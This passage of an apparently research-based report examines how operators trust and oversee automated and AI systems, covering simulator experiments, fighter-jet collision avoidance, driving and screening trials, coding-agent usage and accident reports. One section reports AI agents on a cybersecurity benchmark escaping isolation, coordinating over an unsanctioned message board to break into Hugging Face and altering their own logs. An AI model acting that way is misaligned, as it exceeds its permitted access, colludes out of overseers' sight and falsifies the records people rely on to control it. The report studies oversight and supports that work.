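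- The operators' own ratings of "out-of-the-loop" problems (losing touch with what the automation is doing) did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance during failures.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare routine work with failures.

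The first objection is the most serious. Testing how drivers respond to a burst tyre while the supply vehicle's driving model works perfectly would not show what happens when the model fails and steers the vehicle into water. A procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and better automation might help more.

The point about crew numbers is also strong. If eight crews each work under two conditions, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is nearly 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences, so it would usually miss a moderate lumberjack effect. But having few crews cannot explain why measured awareness went up. To explain that, Wickens and colleagues must rely on their objection to the measure, which Jamieson and Skraaning had partly anticipated. In slides from a 2018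 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked in another experiment. This shows that the measure picks up something, though perhaps not how well a crew understands the plant's current state.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their conclusion. They returned to the first objection in 2024. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* argues that an overly narrow definition of automation failure limits what models of human performance can explain, and reviews three aviation incidents that challenge such a definition. They have a point, because a driver whose vehicle enters the water faces the same danger whether the fault was in the driving model or in a sensor that fed it bad data. But this argument supports their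 experiment only if the valve fault made the procedure system mislead the crews, and Wickens and colleagues saw no sign that it did.

The 2018 slides add evidence against the model, but much of it is weak. In an earlier experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on failures, awareness or workload. The published statistics imply that the experiment had only about six participants. The slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

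Jamieson and Skraaning also listed six studies in realistic settings, including two of their own. None of the three that tested failures found that more automation made performance worse. But in both this list and the meta-analysis, a difference that is not statistically significant is entered as zero, so a study too small to detect an effect counts as evidence of no effect.

A more basic disagreement underlies the statistics, about whether simple experiments can predict complex work at all. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers should build knowledge by observing complex ones. They had earlier tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation and found that almost any ranking was possible, depending on whether they counted actions, durations or types of device. If they are right, testers may be unable to measure the degree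 of automation in a real control room. Their argument also limits their own result, since a finding from one complex plant may not hold in another.

The dispute is unresolved. Wickens and colleagues have shown that the trade-off occurs in laboratory tasks and that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute it, but they accept Jamieson and Skraaning's finding that there is little evidence for it among professionals in realistic settings. Designers take a bigger risk by assuming that licensed crews are immune to the effect than by assuming that they aren't, but they can't say how large it would be.

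Testers can examine the trade-off in their own system with four conditions: low and high automation, each with the automation working and with it giving wrong instructions. Suppose convoys are delayed as follows:

| | Automation works | Automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High automation | 6 minutes | 90 minutes |

This is a clear lumberjack pattern, but high automation still gives the shorter average delay if it fails in fewer than one run in 16. The army might still prefer low automation if a 90-minute delay would leave troops without ammunition.

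*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for nearly a billion people with no training in it. Researchers established the classic effects with people trained for a limited task, and it is still unknown whether these effects persist, intensify or change among untrained users.

### Students and former operators in nuclear simulators

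Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, so the NRC has tried to find out when other people can take their place in simulator studies. In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023), university students acted as reactor operators on a simplified simulator. They did three kinds of task: checking an instrument once, watching an instrument to detect a change, and operating a control. They could not do tasks that depend on deep knowledge of the plant, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. The researchers reduced the number of controls by 43 percent to make the job about as complex for novices as the full panels are for operators, according to *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues).

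In this approach, called "equal but different", the simulator is easier than a real control room but is meant to produce a similar workload. Lin, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (2022) by comparing 71 students with 48 former operators. Eighteen of the former operators used the same type of touchscreen simulator as the students, and the other 30 used a full-size control room replica with physical switches.

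| Result | Students and former operators, touchscreen | Former operators, touchscreen and full-size |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | No significant difference | High for 1 of 18 on the touchscreen and 12 of 30 on the full-size simulator |
| Detection as the most demanding task | Held for both groups | Held for only one of the two crew roles on the full-size simulator |
| Brain activity | No significant difference | Similar pattern across tasks, larger changes on the full-size simulator |

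Changing the simulator seems to have mattered more than changing the participants. Lin and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that novices can serve as models of experts. With groups of 71 and 18, the study would probably miss a difference in workload smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups' workloads were equal. Similar workload would not imply similar decisions either, since a student and an operator may both find an emergency moderately demanding while only the operator knows what to do.

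The touchscreen and full-size simulator ratings are hard to compare because several other differences could have affected them. The touchscreen was in Maryland and the full-size simulator in Tennessee, and operators averaged 46 years old at the first and 55 at the second. The procedure had 48 steps on the touchscreen and 69 on the full-size simulator. Operators rated their workload after each type of task on the touchscreen, but after the whole scenario on the full-size simulator.

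On the touchscreen, the operator responsible for the rest of the plant reported more workload than the reactor operator, but on the full-size simulator the reactor operator reported more. A designer who had used the touchscreen results to decide which crew member needed help would have chosen the wrong one. The hardest task also changed, perhaps because the second operator had only one detection step out of 39 on the full-size simulator.

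The simpler equipment also created difficulties. Former operators were about twice as frustrated with the touchscreen and asked three times as often for instructions to be repeated. A later NRC reanalysis found that both students and operators needed repeated attempts to carry out some actions. Testers who use a touchscreen in place of switches may therefore blame the procedure for errors that the screen caused.

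All these experiments had limited organisational fidelity, because a researcher played the senior operator who directs the crew. The NRC did this deliberately to keep every crew on the same path, since real crews can deal with an emergency in many ways, which makes their results hard to compare. But the experiments can't show whether a crew would have chosen that path, or whether a junior operator would have challenged a bad order.

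Watkins and colleagues used the method to compare two levels of automation. In "management by consent", the automation acts only if the operator approves, and in "management by exception", it acts unless the operator objects. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Management by exception sped up some responses but raised workload in some cases, especially on simpler tasks, which the lumberjack model would not predict. People who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. An army could measure that expectation before training and show recruits who hold it a few failures early.

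### Several machines and crews

Operators who supervise several machines may transfer trust from one to another. If one drone keeps failing, a pilot may start to distrust others that work well. Something similar happened in Shaw's experiment, where the students who did not know their drones' accuracy trusted one bad drone and three good ones about equally.

Researchers have also used a cockpit simulator to study whether 13 fighter pilots' trust in one drone affected their trust in another. Pilots are much closer to the intended users than students are, and a cockpit gives them other work to do while they supervise, but the sample is small. Suppose each of 13 pilots rates a reliable drone twice, once beside another reliable drone and once beside a faulty one. The study then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in trust only if the average change is at least 0.85 times the standard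 deviation of the pilots' individual changes. Such a study could provide convincing evidence that trust spreads, but it could easily miss a moderate effect.

Whether pilots should distrust the other drones after one fails also depends on whether the drones share software. Distrusting the rest is sensible if one drone misidentifies a target and they all run the same model, but not if one has a bent propeller. A trial should include both kinds of fault and tell pilots enough to distinguish them, because a pilot who loses trust in every drone after either fault is not calibrated.

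Armed robotic ground vehicles raise a further problem because a crew, rather than one person, operates them. In the US Army's Wingman programme, soldiers in a crewed Humvee controlled an armed, unmanned one, and researchers studied such crews in a simulator and on gunnery ranges. In a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers in two converted Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robotic vehicles built on old M113 carriers. When one soldier drives the robot and another aims its gun, a shot may be late because the driver positioned the vehicle badly, the gunner had doubts, the commander was slow to give permission or the radio link lagged. Testers need time-stamped records of all four to identify the cause.

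Individual trust scores are hard to interpret in a vehicle crew. If the gunner distrusts the targeting software and the commander trusts it, their average describes neither of them, and the commander's view may decide whether the crew fires. Crewmates' results are also not independent, so twelve soldiers in two vehicles provide only two examples of how a crew works together.

### Golden crews

A golden crew is a hand-picked crew that makes a system look better than it would with ordinary users. Its members may be the best drivers in the brigade, the contractor's own staff, or soldiers who have worked with the developers for a year. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because a commander who has to lend soldiers to an important trial will naturally send good ones, and a programme office with an expensive prototype will want careful people to handle it.

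Selecting the fastest drivers for an exercise can greatly change its results. Suppose drivers take an average of 40 seconds to set up the supply vehicle, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds and a normal distribution. The fastest tenth average about 26 seconds. If the army's limit is 30 seconds, every driver in a crew picked from that tenth will meet it, but almost nine in ten drivers overall will not.

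Experienced users also learn to work around a system's weaknesses, often without thinking about it. A driver who helped to develop the vehicle may take over before every puddle, so the testers never learn that the vehicle can't recognise water. They will then attribute to the vehicle performance that depended on the driver's knowledge. The driver's trust ratings will also be well calibrated, but they will reflect a year with the developers rather than the five-day course that recruits will get.

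A golden crew can also make a system look less useful than it is. Excellent drivers gain little from a warning that would save a tired recruit, so a trial with them might lead the army to reject a good alarm. More often the bias favours the new system, especially if the golden crew uses it while an ordinary crew uses the old one. Assigning crews to the two systems at random removes that advantage, but if all the crews are golden, the result applies only to crews like them.

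Under the Department of Defense's guidebook, testers should evaluate training with representative troops. In practice, they should draw drivers at random from the units that will receive the vehicle, give them only the planned training, and report the drivers' experience and how many were replaced or dropped out. They should also keep the contractor's engineers away from the crews during the trial. If an engineer reminds drivers to switch on the terrain display, the trial can't show whether they would have done so unprompted.

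## Field trials, usage records and accident reports

Operators in the field use a system for their own reasons and bear the consequences of its mistakes, so their behaviour can be more informative than behaviour in a simulator. However, researchers rarely choose who uses the system or when it fails, and they may never learn whether its output was right. Field evidence comes from trials and long-term studies, which follow selected people over a set period; usage records, which log what everyone does; and accident reports, which reconstruct single events.

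### Fighter pilots and an automatic pull-up

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in September 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and hands control back. Pilots can override it or switch it off. Its algorithms are conventional, not learned, but it is a severe test of trust because it takes control from a pilot whose life is at stake. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

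Earlier systems relied mainly on warnings, which are no help to a pilot who has blacked out. But an automatic pull-up that comes too early interferes with the mission. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers set the timing. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that limit and the last moment at which a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. If pilots would pull up with 1.5 seconds to spare, the system has to act within those 1.5 seconds to avoid both a nuisance pull-up and a crash. In interviews with 15 test pilots, the system's ability to avoid false alarms emerged as the main reason they trusted it.

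Test pilots know far more about a system than most of its users. The Air Force Research Laboratory also studied operational F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018, and Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
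| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. A video of the system saving a student pilot was the turning point in the second year. Pilots also began triggering the manoeuvre themselves in training. Trust kept rising that year, even though concern grew about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year, engineers were preparing a fix, and pilots could understand and predict the problem.

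About two thirds of pilots still had not experienced a real activation by then, so their trust must have come from training, practice and other people's stories. The study cannot separate these influences, because it had no comparison group and engineers used the pilots' comments to improve the system while the research continued. The number of respondents also fell from 142 in the first year to 77 in the third. If 71 of the first-year pilots had trusted the system highly and only sceptics had stopped responding, the share with high trust would have risen from 50 to 92 percent without anyone changing their mind. The pilots' accounts of the saves make such an extreme case unlikely. Separate results for pilots who took part in all three years would show whether their trust had risen.

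Whether this very high trust was also calibrated depends on how well the system works. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so they may differ because one is older. Each save involves a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. An unconscious student would almost certainly have died, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The laboratory's statement that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is a different kind of evidence from the saves, since Lyons and colleagues describe 98 percent as a design figure based on past accidents.

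Nuisance activations are harder to count. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, quotes a pilot whose test squadron had three in 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, 600 F-16s each flying 200 hours a year would have 360 nuisance activations a year, compared with about a dozen saves over several years. The estimate is rough because test squadrons fly differently from other units, but it suggests that most activations pilots experience are unnecessary. This may be why the videos of real saves mattered so much.

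The display has two arrows, called chevrons, that move towards each other as a pull-up approaches. Pilots liked them because they made the system predictable, but Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might also use them to fly closer to the ground. After the first year of the operational study, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that such a cue could change how pilots fly. By the third year, the chevrons were part of training for strafing (firing at ground targets). In a survey, this would look like healthy trust in a transparent system. To find out whether risk-taking had increased, researchers would need flight data on how low pilots flew before and after the chevrons arrived.

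### A Tesla at the Air Force Academy

Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Modeling Human-Machine Teaming and Trust in Automation*, object that participants in laboratory studies have nothing to lose if the automation fails. They equipped a Tesla Model X at the US Air Force Academy with eye tracking, cameras, sensors for the heart, skin and brain, and a recorder for acceleration, braking and steering.

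In a parking experiment that Nathan Tenhundfeld and colleagues published in 2020, some drivers saw a demonstration of the car's automatic parking and others only heard how it worked. Those who only heard about it intervened more at first, but the difference soon disappeared. Drivers also looked at the central display less as the trials went on. The researchers interpreted this as a possible sign of falling distrust, although it could also mean drivers were becoming less careful.

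de Visser, Phillips and colleagues, in *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, compared two manoeuvres. Drivers trusted automated parallel parking more than automated perpendicular parking, which was less efficient than parking by hand. In a separate survey, owners of cars with these features also reported using the parallel version more. The researchers conclude that drivers' trust was calibrated even though the automation often made errors. Strictly, the comparison shows that drivers ranked the two functions correctly. They could have done so while trusting both too much.

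*Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (2023) draws on conversations among 50 people in 18 groups. Each group drove three loops of about 15 minutes on the academy's roads while cameras recorded what they said. One driver had Autopilot on when a deer crossed the road, waited for the car to stop, and took over at the last moment when it did not. Another driver noticed that a cyclist was missing from the car's display, suspected that the car would not correct for the cyclist, and intervened. A third believed that Autopilot was on when it was off.

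Ten of the 18 groups deliberately tested what the car could do, which is a sensible way to learn a system's limits but dangerous on a public road. Questionnaires would probably have missed this, since few include questions about such experiments. The study cannot show how often drivers would choose to use Autopilot, because the researchers told them to use the automated functions as much as possible. Eighteen groups are also too few to estimate how often drivers take over late, but the deer incident shows that a recently trained driver can wait too long for the car to act.

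### A cancer-screening trial with 106,000 women

Random assignment gives a field trial the comparison group that the pilot study lacked. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram in one group for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*

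| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists with AI raised no more false alarms than those without it, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower in the interim results. They found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some of the additional cancers might have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. In the trial, screening with AI was no worse at preventing cancers from appearing between screenings, and it probably detects more disease early.

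Gommers and colleagues compared two complete ways of working, so their result already includes the effect of any radiologists accepting the AI's advice too readily. It doesn't show how often that happened, or how much of the gain came from the AI's marks rather than from sending high-risk images to two readers. Those details matter more to a developer who wants to improve the display than to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system, which has more use for the overall result.

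The trial also allowed researchers to check decisions against later outcomes, which few field studies of operators can do. When a woman receives a diagnosis between screenings, researchers can go back to her earlier images. But a commander who rejects a warning about an attack route usually never learns what would have happened on that route.

### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI.

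The slowdown was measured with tools that are now far out of date, and 16 people working on familiar code were not typical of all programmers. The error in their self-assessment is more important for testers. They were experts judging their own work on a question with a simple numerical answer, and on average they thought the tools had sped them up. An operator's statement that a system saves time is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has also timed the work.

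METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on these tasks, leaving them out made the measured benefit smaller.

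The same thing could happen in a military trial. Once crews depend on a system, the best crews may refuse to work without it, and commanders may decline to risk a mission for a comparison. A comparison group is easier to set up before the system becomes popular.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

Usage records cover far more people than a trial can. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Users can approve the agent's actions individually or have them all approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work it does after each message), compared with 5 percent for new users.

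Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach may be better supervision, since someone who has to approve every harmless action may stop reading the requests.

But the interruption figures do not show that experienced users are equally attentive. If a user has a 0.5 percent chance of interrupting at each action, a turn with 10 actions has about a 5 percent chance of an interruption, and a turn with 19 actions about 9 percent. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, their interruptions per turn can nearly double with no change in attentiveness. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from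 other users from the start.

More automatic approval can mean better calibration if users have learned which jobs the agent does well, or if the agent has improved. Anthropic has some evidence of improvement. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But people also intervene less when they stop paying attention. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports from interviews with 103 Tesla users that drivers had become complacent over time with Autopilot. Some had put weights on the steering wheel so that they could drive hands-free, and some had slept while driving. A log of interventions could look the same for a sleeping driver as for a well-calibrated one.

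To distinguish them, an analyst needs to know when the system was wrong, as in the reliance experiments. Suppose two programmers each use automatic approval in 40 of 100 sessions, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of each programmer's sessions. The first programmer uses automatic approval for routine jobs, and one of the 40 sessions contains a mistake. The second uses it when tired, and four of the 40 contain mistakes, the number expected by chance. Their approval rates are the same, but only the first has learned where the agent is reliable. Companies could estimate these mistake rates by having experts check a random sample of sessions.

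### The Patriot shootdowns

The evidence on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 is much more detailed than any usage log, but it covers only two events. A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado and published a summary in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world. The system also queried the aircraft's electronic identification and got no reply.

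The crew could see the classification but had little information that might have contradicted it. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. This was a failure of observability even if the screen correctly showed the computer's conclusions.

According to the board, the crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to press a button but perhaps too little to reach a correct diagnosis. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Razin and Alexander are therefore right that the crew had time to hold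 fire. But if the track had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and their training had not prepared them to take that risk on suspicion of a computer error.

The Navy F/A-18C was lost ten days later, after the army had tried to make its batteries safer by keeping launchers on standby. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that when a false missile track appeared, an order came to bring the launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer who gave the order had meant only to prepare for an engagement. People had misunderstood what would happen when they released the launchers from standby.

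A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft in the millions. At one fatal error per million encounters, two million encounters would produce two shootdowns on average. Pre-war testing used hundreds of simulated tracks, too few to distinguish that error rate from zero.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

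In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

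Each agent's record showed only part of a plan that hundreds of agents shared. METR also found clear signs that agents had altered at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records, so some entries did not show what had really happened. The alterations it found were small, but it could not rule out more skilful ones. There was too much material for people to read, so METR had to give much of the analysis to AI models that it describes as often unreliable. Most tests of observability assume that the display or log is accurate and that the operator has time to read it, but neither assumption was safe here.

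METR's findings show why the agents' activity was hard to see in the records. Because METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the findings do not show what OpenAI's staff noticed at the time or whether they could have intervened sooner. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact unpublished information. METR states that, apart from cases noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

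### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

There is much less evidence about human review in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Pentagon data, the total was 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

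A rate of a thousand targets a day does not show how long anyone spent checking each one. Working around the clock, a single reviewer would have had 86 seconds per target, while 100 people working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, what information they had besides the AI's output, how many targets they rejected and how many of those decisions were right.

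In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on oversight make this a reasonable concern, but the testimony is about a risk and does not establish how well reviewers worked in this campaign.

Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. They expect operators to distrust and bypass models whose weaknesses nobody has had time to map, but they warn that operators might instead defer to such models because the output is fluent. Usage records could show which happens in each unit, if the department keeps them.

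### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators usually have no comparison group. Suppose nine out of ten drivers whose vehicles crashed had reported high trust. This would not be evidence that trust causes crashes if nine out of ten other drivers also reported high trust, and investigators would have to survey those drivers to find out.

Accident records often omit near misses. The driver who braked late for the deer would not appear in accident statistics, and we know about it only because a research camera was running. The day after the Tornado was lost, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody died, and the event is on record largely because it damaged the radar. If other Patriot crews doubted a false track and held fire, their decisions would be the best evidence about what prevents shootdowns, but there would be few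 records of them.

Hindsight distorts how investigators read the remaining evidence. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing how an event ended made people judge that outcome to have been more likely. An investigator who knows that the track was a Tornado aircraft can easily find the clues that pointed to it. A fairer test of the crew's judgement would be to show other trained crews the recorded data, mixed with real missile tracks, and count how many fire at the Tornado.

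Secrecy also biases the public record, because armies classify their failures, companies protect their products, and those who decide which reports to release may have reasons to prefer a flattering account. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Systematic logging would also help record near misses, as long as staff can report them without fear of punishment.

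### On-board recording and staged fielding

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that every decision-making system have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data". They wrote the report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. Each system would record its own activity, and a secure pipeline would collect the data from exercises and operational missions that testers could not otherwise observe. Porter and colleagues also want testers to have rights to these data and to the decision software, because contractors' proprietary claims have already prevented testers from examining several systems.

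For research on operators, the recorder would have to store more than the machine's decisions. In the supply vehicle, it should save how the driving model classified the ground, what the screen showed, what the driver did and when, and which software version was running. It should also save this data on runs without an accident, since these provide the comparison group and the near misses that accident reports lack. The July 2026 incident suggests also keeping the record where the system cannot change it. Testers would still need short interviews to find out why a driver did nothing.

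Porter and colleagues' second proposal is for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. They compare these systems to medical residents, who start with low-risk work under supervision. Developers would train the system in all its functions, but the army would first certify and field only the least risky one. While doing that job, the system would also work out how it would use the riskier functions, without using them. Testers would use these data to decide when to allow more risk and reduce supervision.

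The army could begin by letting the vehicle recommend routes while a soldier steers. Suppose drivers go around deep water 1,000 times, and the records show that the driving model would have entered it 30 times. The army has measured a 3 percent failure rate and found where the failures occur, without losing a vehicle. But it has not learned how many of those 30 errors a driver would have caught while supervising, because the drivers were steering and had to watch the ground. Before the vehicle drives itself near water, drivers should supervise it on easier routes with planted faults, so that testers can measure how well they notice and respond. The operator's job changes each time the machine takes on another function, so good results from one stage do not show that operators can do the job at the next.

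## What a laboratory result says about the field

An army that fields a system in stages has to judge before each stage how far the results of the previous one still apply. The largest step is usually from the laboratory or simulator to the field. Whether a finding still applies there depends on its external validity, meaning whether it holds for people, systems, tasks and settings other than those tested.

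Suppose drivers in a simulator notice water sooner with a spoken alarm than with a flashing icon. To conclude that the alarm will also help convoy drivers, a tester has to accept three premises:

- The effect is real. The alarm made the simulator drivers faster, and the difference was not due to chance or a flaw in the experiment.
- The same causes operate in the field. If the alarm works because drivers hear it, convoy drivers must be able to hear it too.
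- Nothing in the field cancels the effect. If the alarm goes off at every puddle, drivers may mute it.

Statistical tests address only the first premise. The other two depend on knowledge of convoys that the experiment does not provide. A tester who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are independent, can be only 73 percent sure of all three. Even then, the tester can conclude only that the alarm will help, not by how much.

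### The case for laboratory work

In *Examining External Validity Issues In Research With Human Operation Of Unmanned Vehicles*, Fincannon, Keebler and Jentsch (2014) defend laboratory research on the people who operate unmanned vehicles. They argue that when laboratory and field results differ, the difference may come from the specifics of the field as much as from any weakness of the laboratory. Field findings will not always generalise to future uses either, so field trials also depend on an argument that their results will generalise.

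For example, a battalion might try the alarm in a desert in July and find no benefit, because its drivers keep the windows open and can't hear it. That result is correct for those drivers, but the quiet simulator could be the better guide for a winter convoy with closed windows.

Fincannon and colleagues also hold that researchers can test hypotheses about the real world in a laboratory. To test whether drivers miss spoken alarms because they are listening to the radio, researchers can vary only the radio traffic in a simulator, which is hardly possible in a convoy. A laboratory study can also show that something is possible. If one driver stops the vehicle in the middle of a ford because two buttons look alike, the designers should change the buttons without needing to know how often the mistake would happen.

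This defence shows that laboratory findings can hold in the field, but each finding still needs its own argument. The two kinds of evidence are also not equal, because a trial with the intended drivers on the intended ground differs from actual use in fewer ways than a simulator does. Fincannon and colleagues themselves want researchers to combine laboratory and field evidence.

### Paired results from the laboratory and the field

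Psychologists have checked how often laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory by comparing them with field studies of the same question. In 1999 Craig Anderson and colleagues did this for 38 topics and found close agreement. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported a correlation of about 0.7 between the two sets of effects. In 30 pairs, or 14 percent, the field effect went in the opposite direction from the laboratory effect.

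Laboratory and field results agreed most closely in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and most of the reversals came from social psychology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests this may be because workplace researchers often try to reproduce the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to produce the same feelings by different means. Mitchell calls external validity "a concept you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting".

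Research on operators is about people at work, which is encouraging, but its many online experiments with novices reproduce very little of a workplace.

*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (Vanhove and Harms, 2015), a later meta-analysis of work-related findings, found weaker agreement. Across 203 matched pairs of effects, the average correlation was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field, equivalent to about 6 and 2 percent of the variation in an outcome, respectively. The order of the effects from small to large also matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.61. Agreement in both size and order was better when the outcome was an attitude, so laboratory findings about trust ratings may carry over to the field better than findings about performance.

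Coppock and Green (2015) compared laboratory and field experiments from across the social sciences. They reported a correlation of 0.64 between laboratory and field results, or 0.80 after adjusting for random error in the estimates. Corrected calculations give 0.65 and 0.73.

### Why direction carries over better than size

None of these correlations shows that effects are the same size in both settings. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1.

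A standardised effect can be smaller in the field than in the laboratory even when the intervention works just as well. Suppose the spoken alarm cuts drivers' detection time by one second in both settings. In the simulator, detection times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, so the alarm's effect is 0.5 standard deviations. In convoys, weather, fatigue and radio traffic raise the standard deviation to 4 seconds, so the effect falls to 0.25.

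Selective publication exaggerates laboratory effects, which weakens the premise that the effect is real. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations and an experiment has 20 drivers in each group, the observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be more than twice the true effect.

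Reversing an effect takes a larger change than altering its size. Suppose moving to the field shifts effects up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A laboratory effect of 0.2 would then reverse 25 percent of the time, and one of 0.8 less than 1 percent. This fits Mitchell's finding that large effects carried over more reliably than medium and small ones. A tester who sees a large difference in the simulator can therefore recommend the alarm over the icon with some confidence, but can't promise the army a particular reduction in accidents.

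### Five failures a day or one every 20 days

Researchers need failures to study oversight, so they include plenty of them in their experiments. An operator who handles 50 cases a day encounters five failures daily if the system is 90 percent reliable, which suits an experiment. At 99.9 percent reliability, which is closer to what an army would want to field, the same operator encounters one failure every 20 days.

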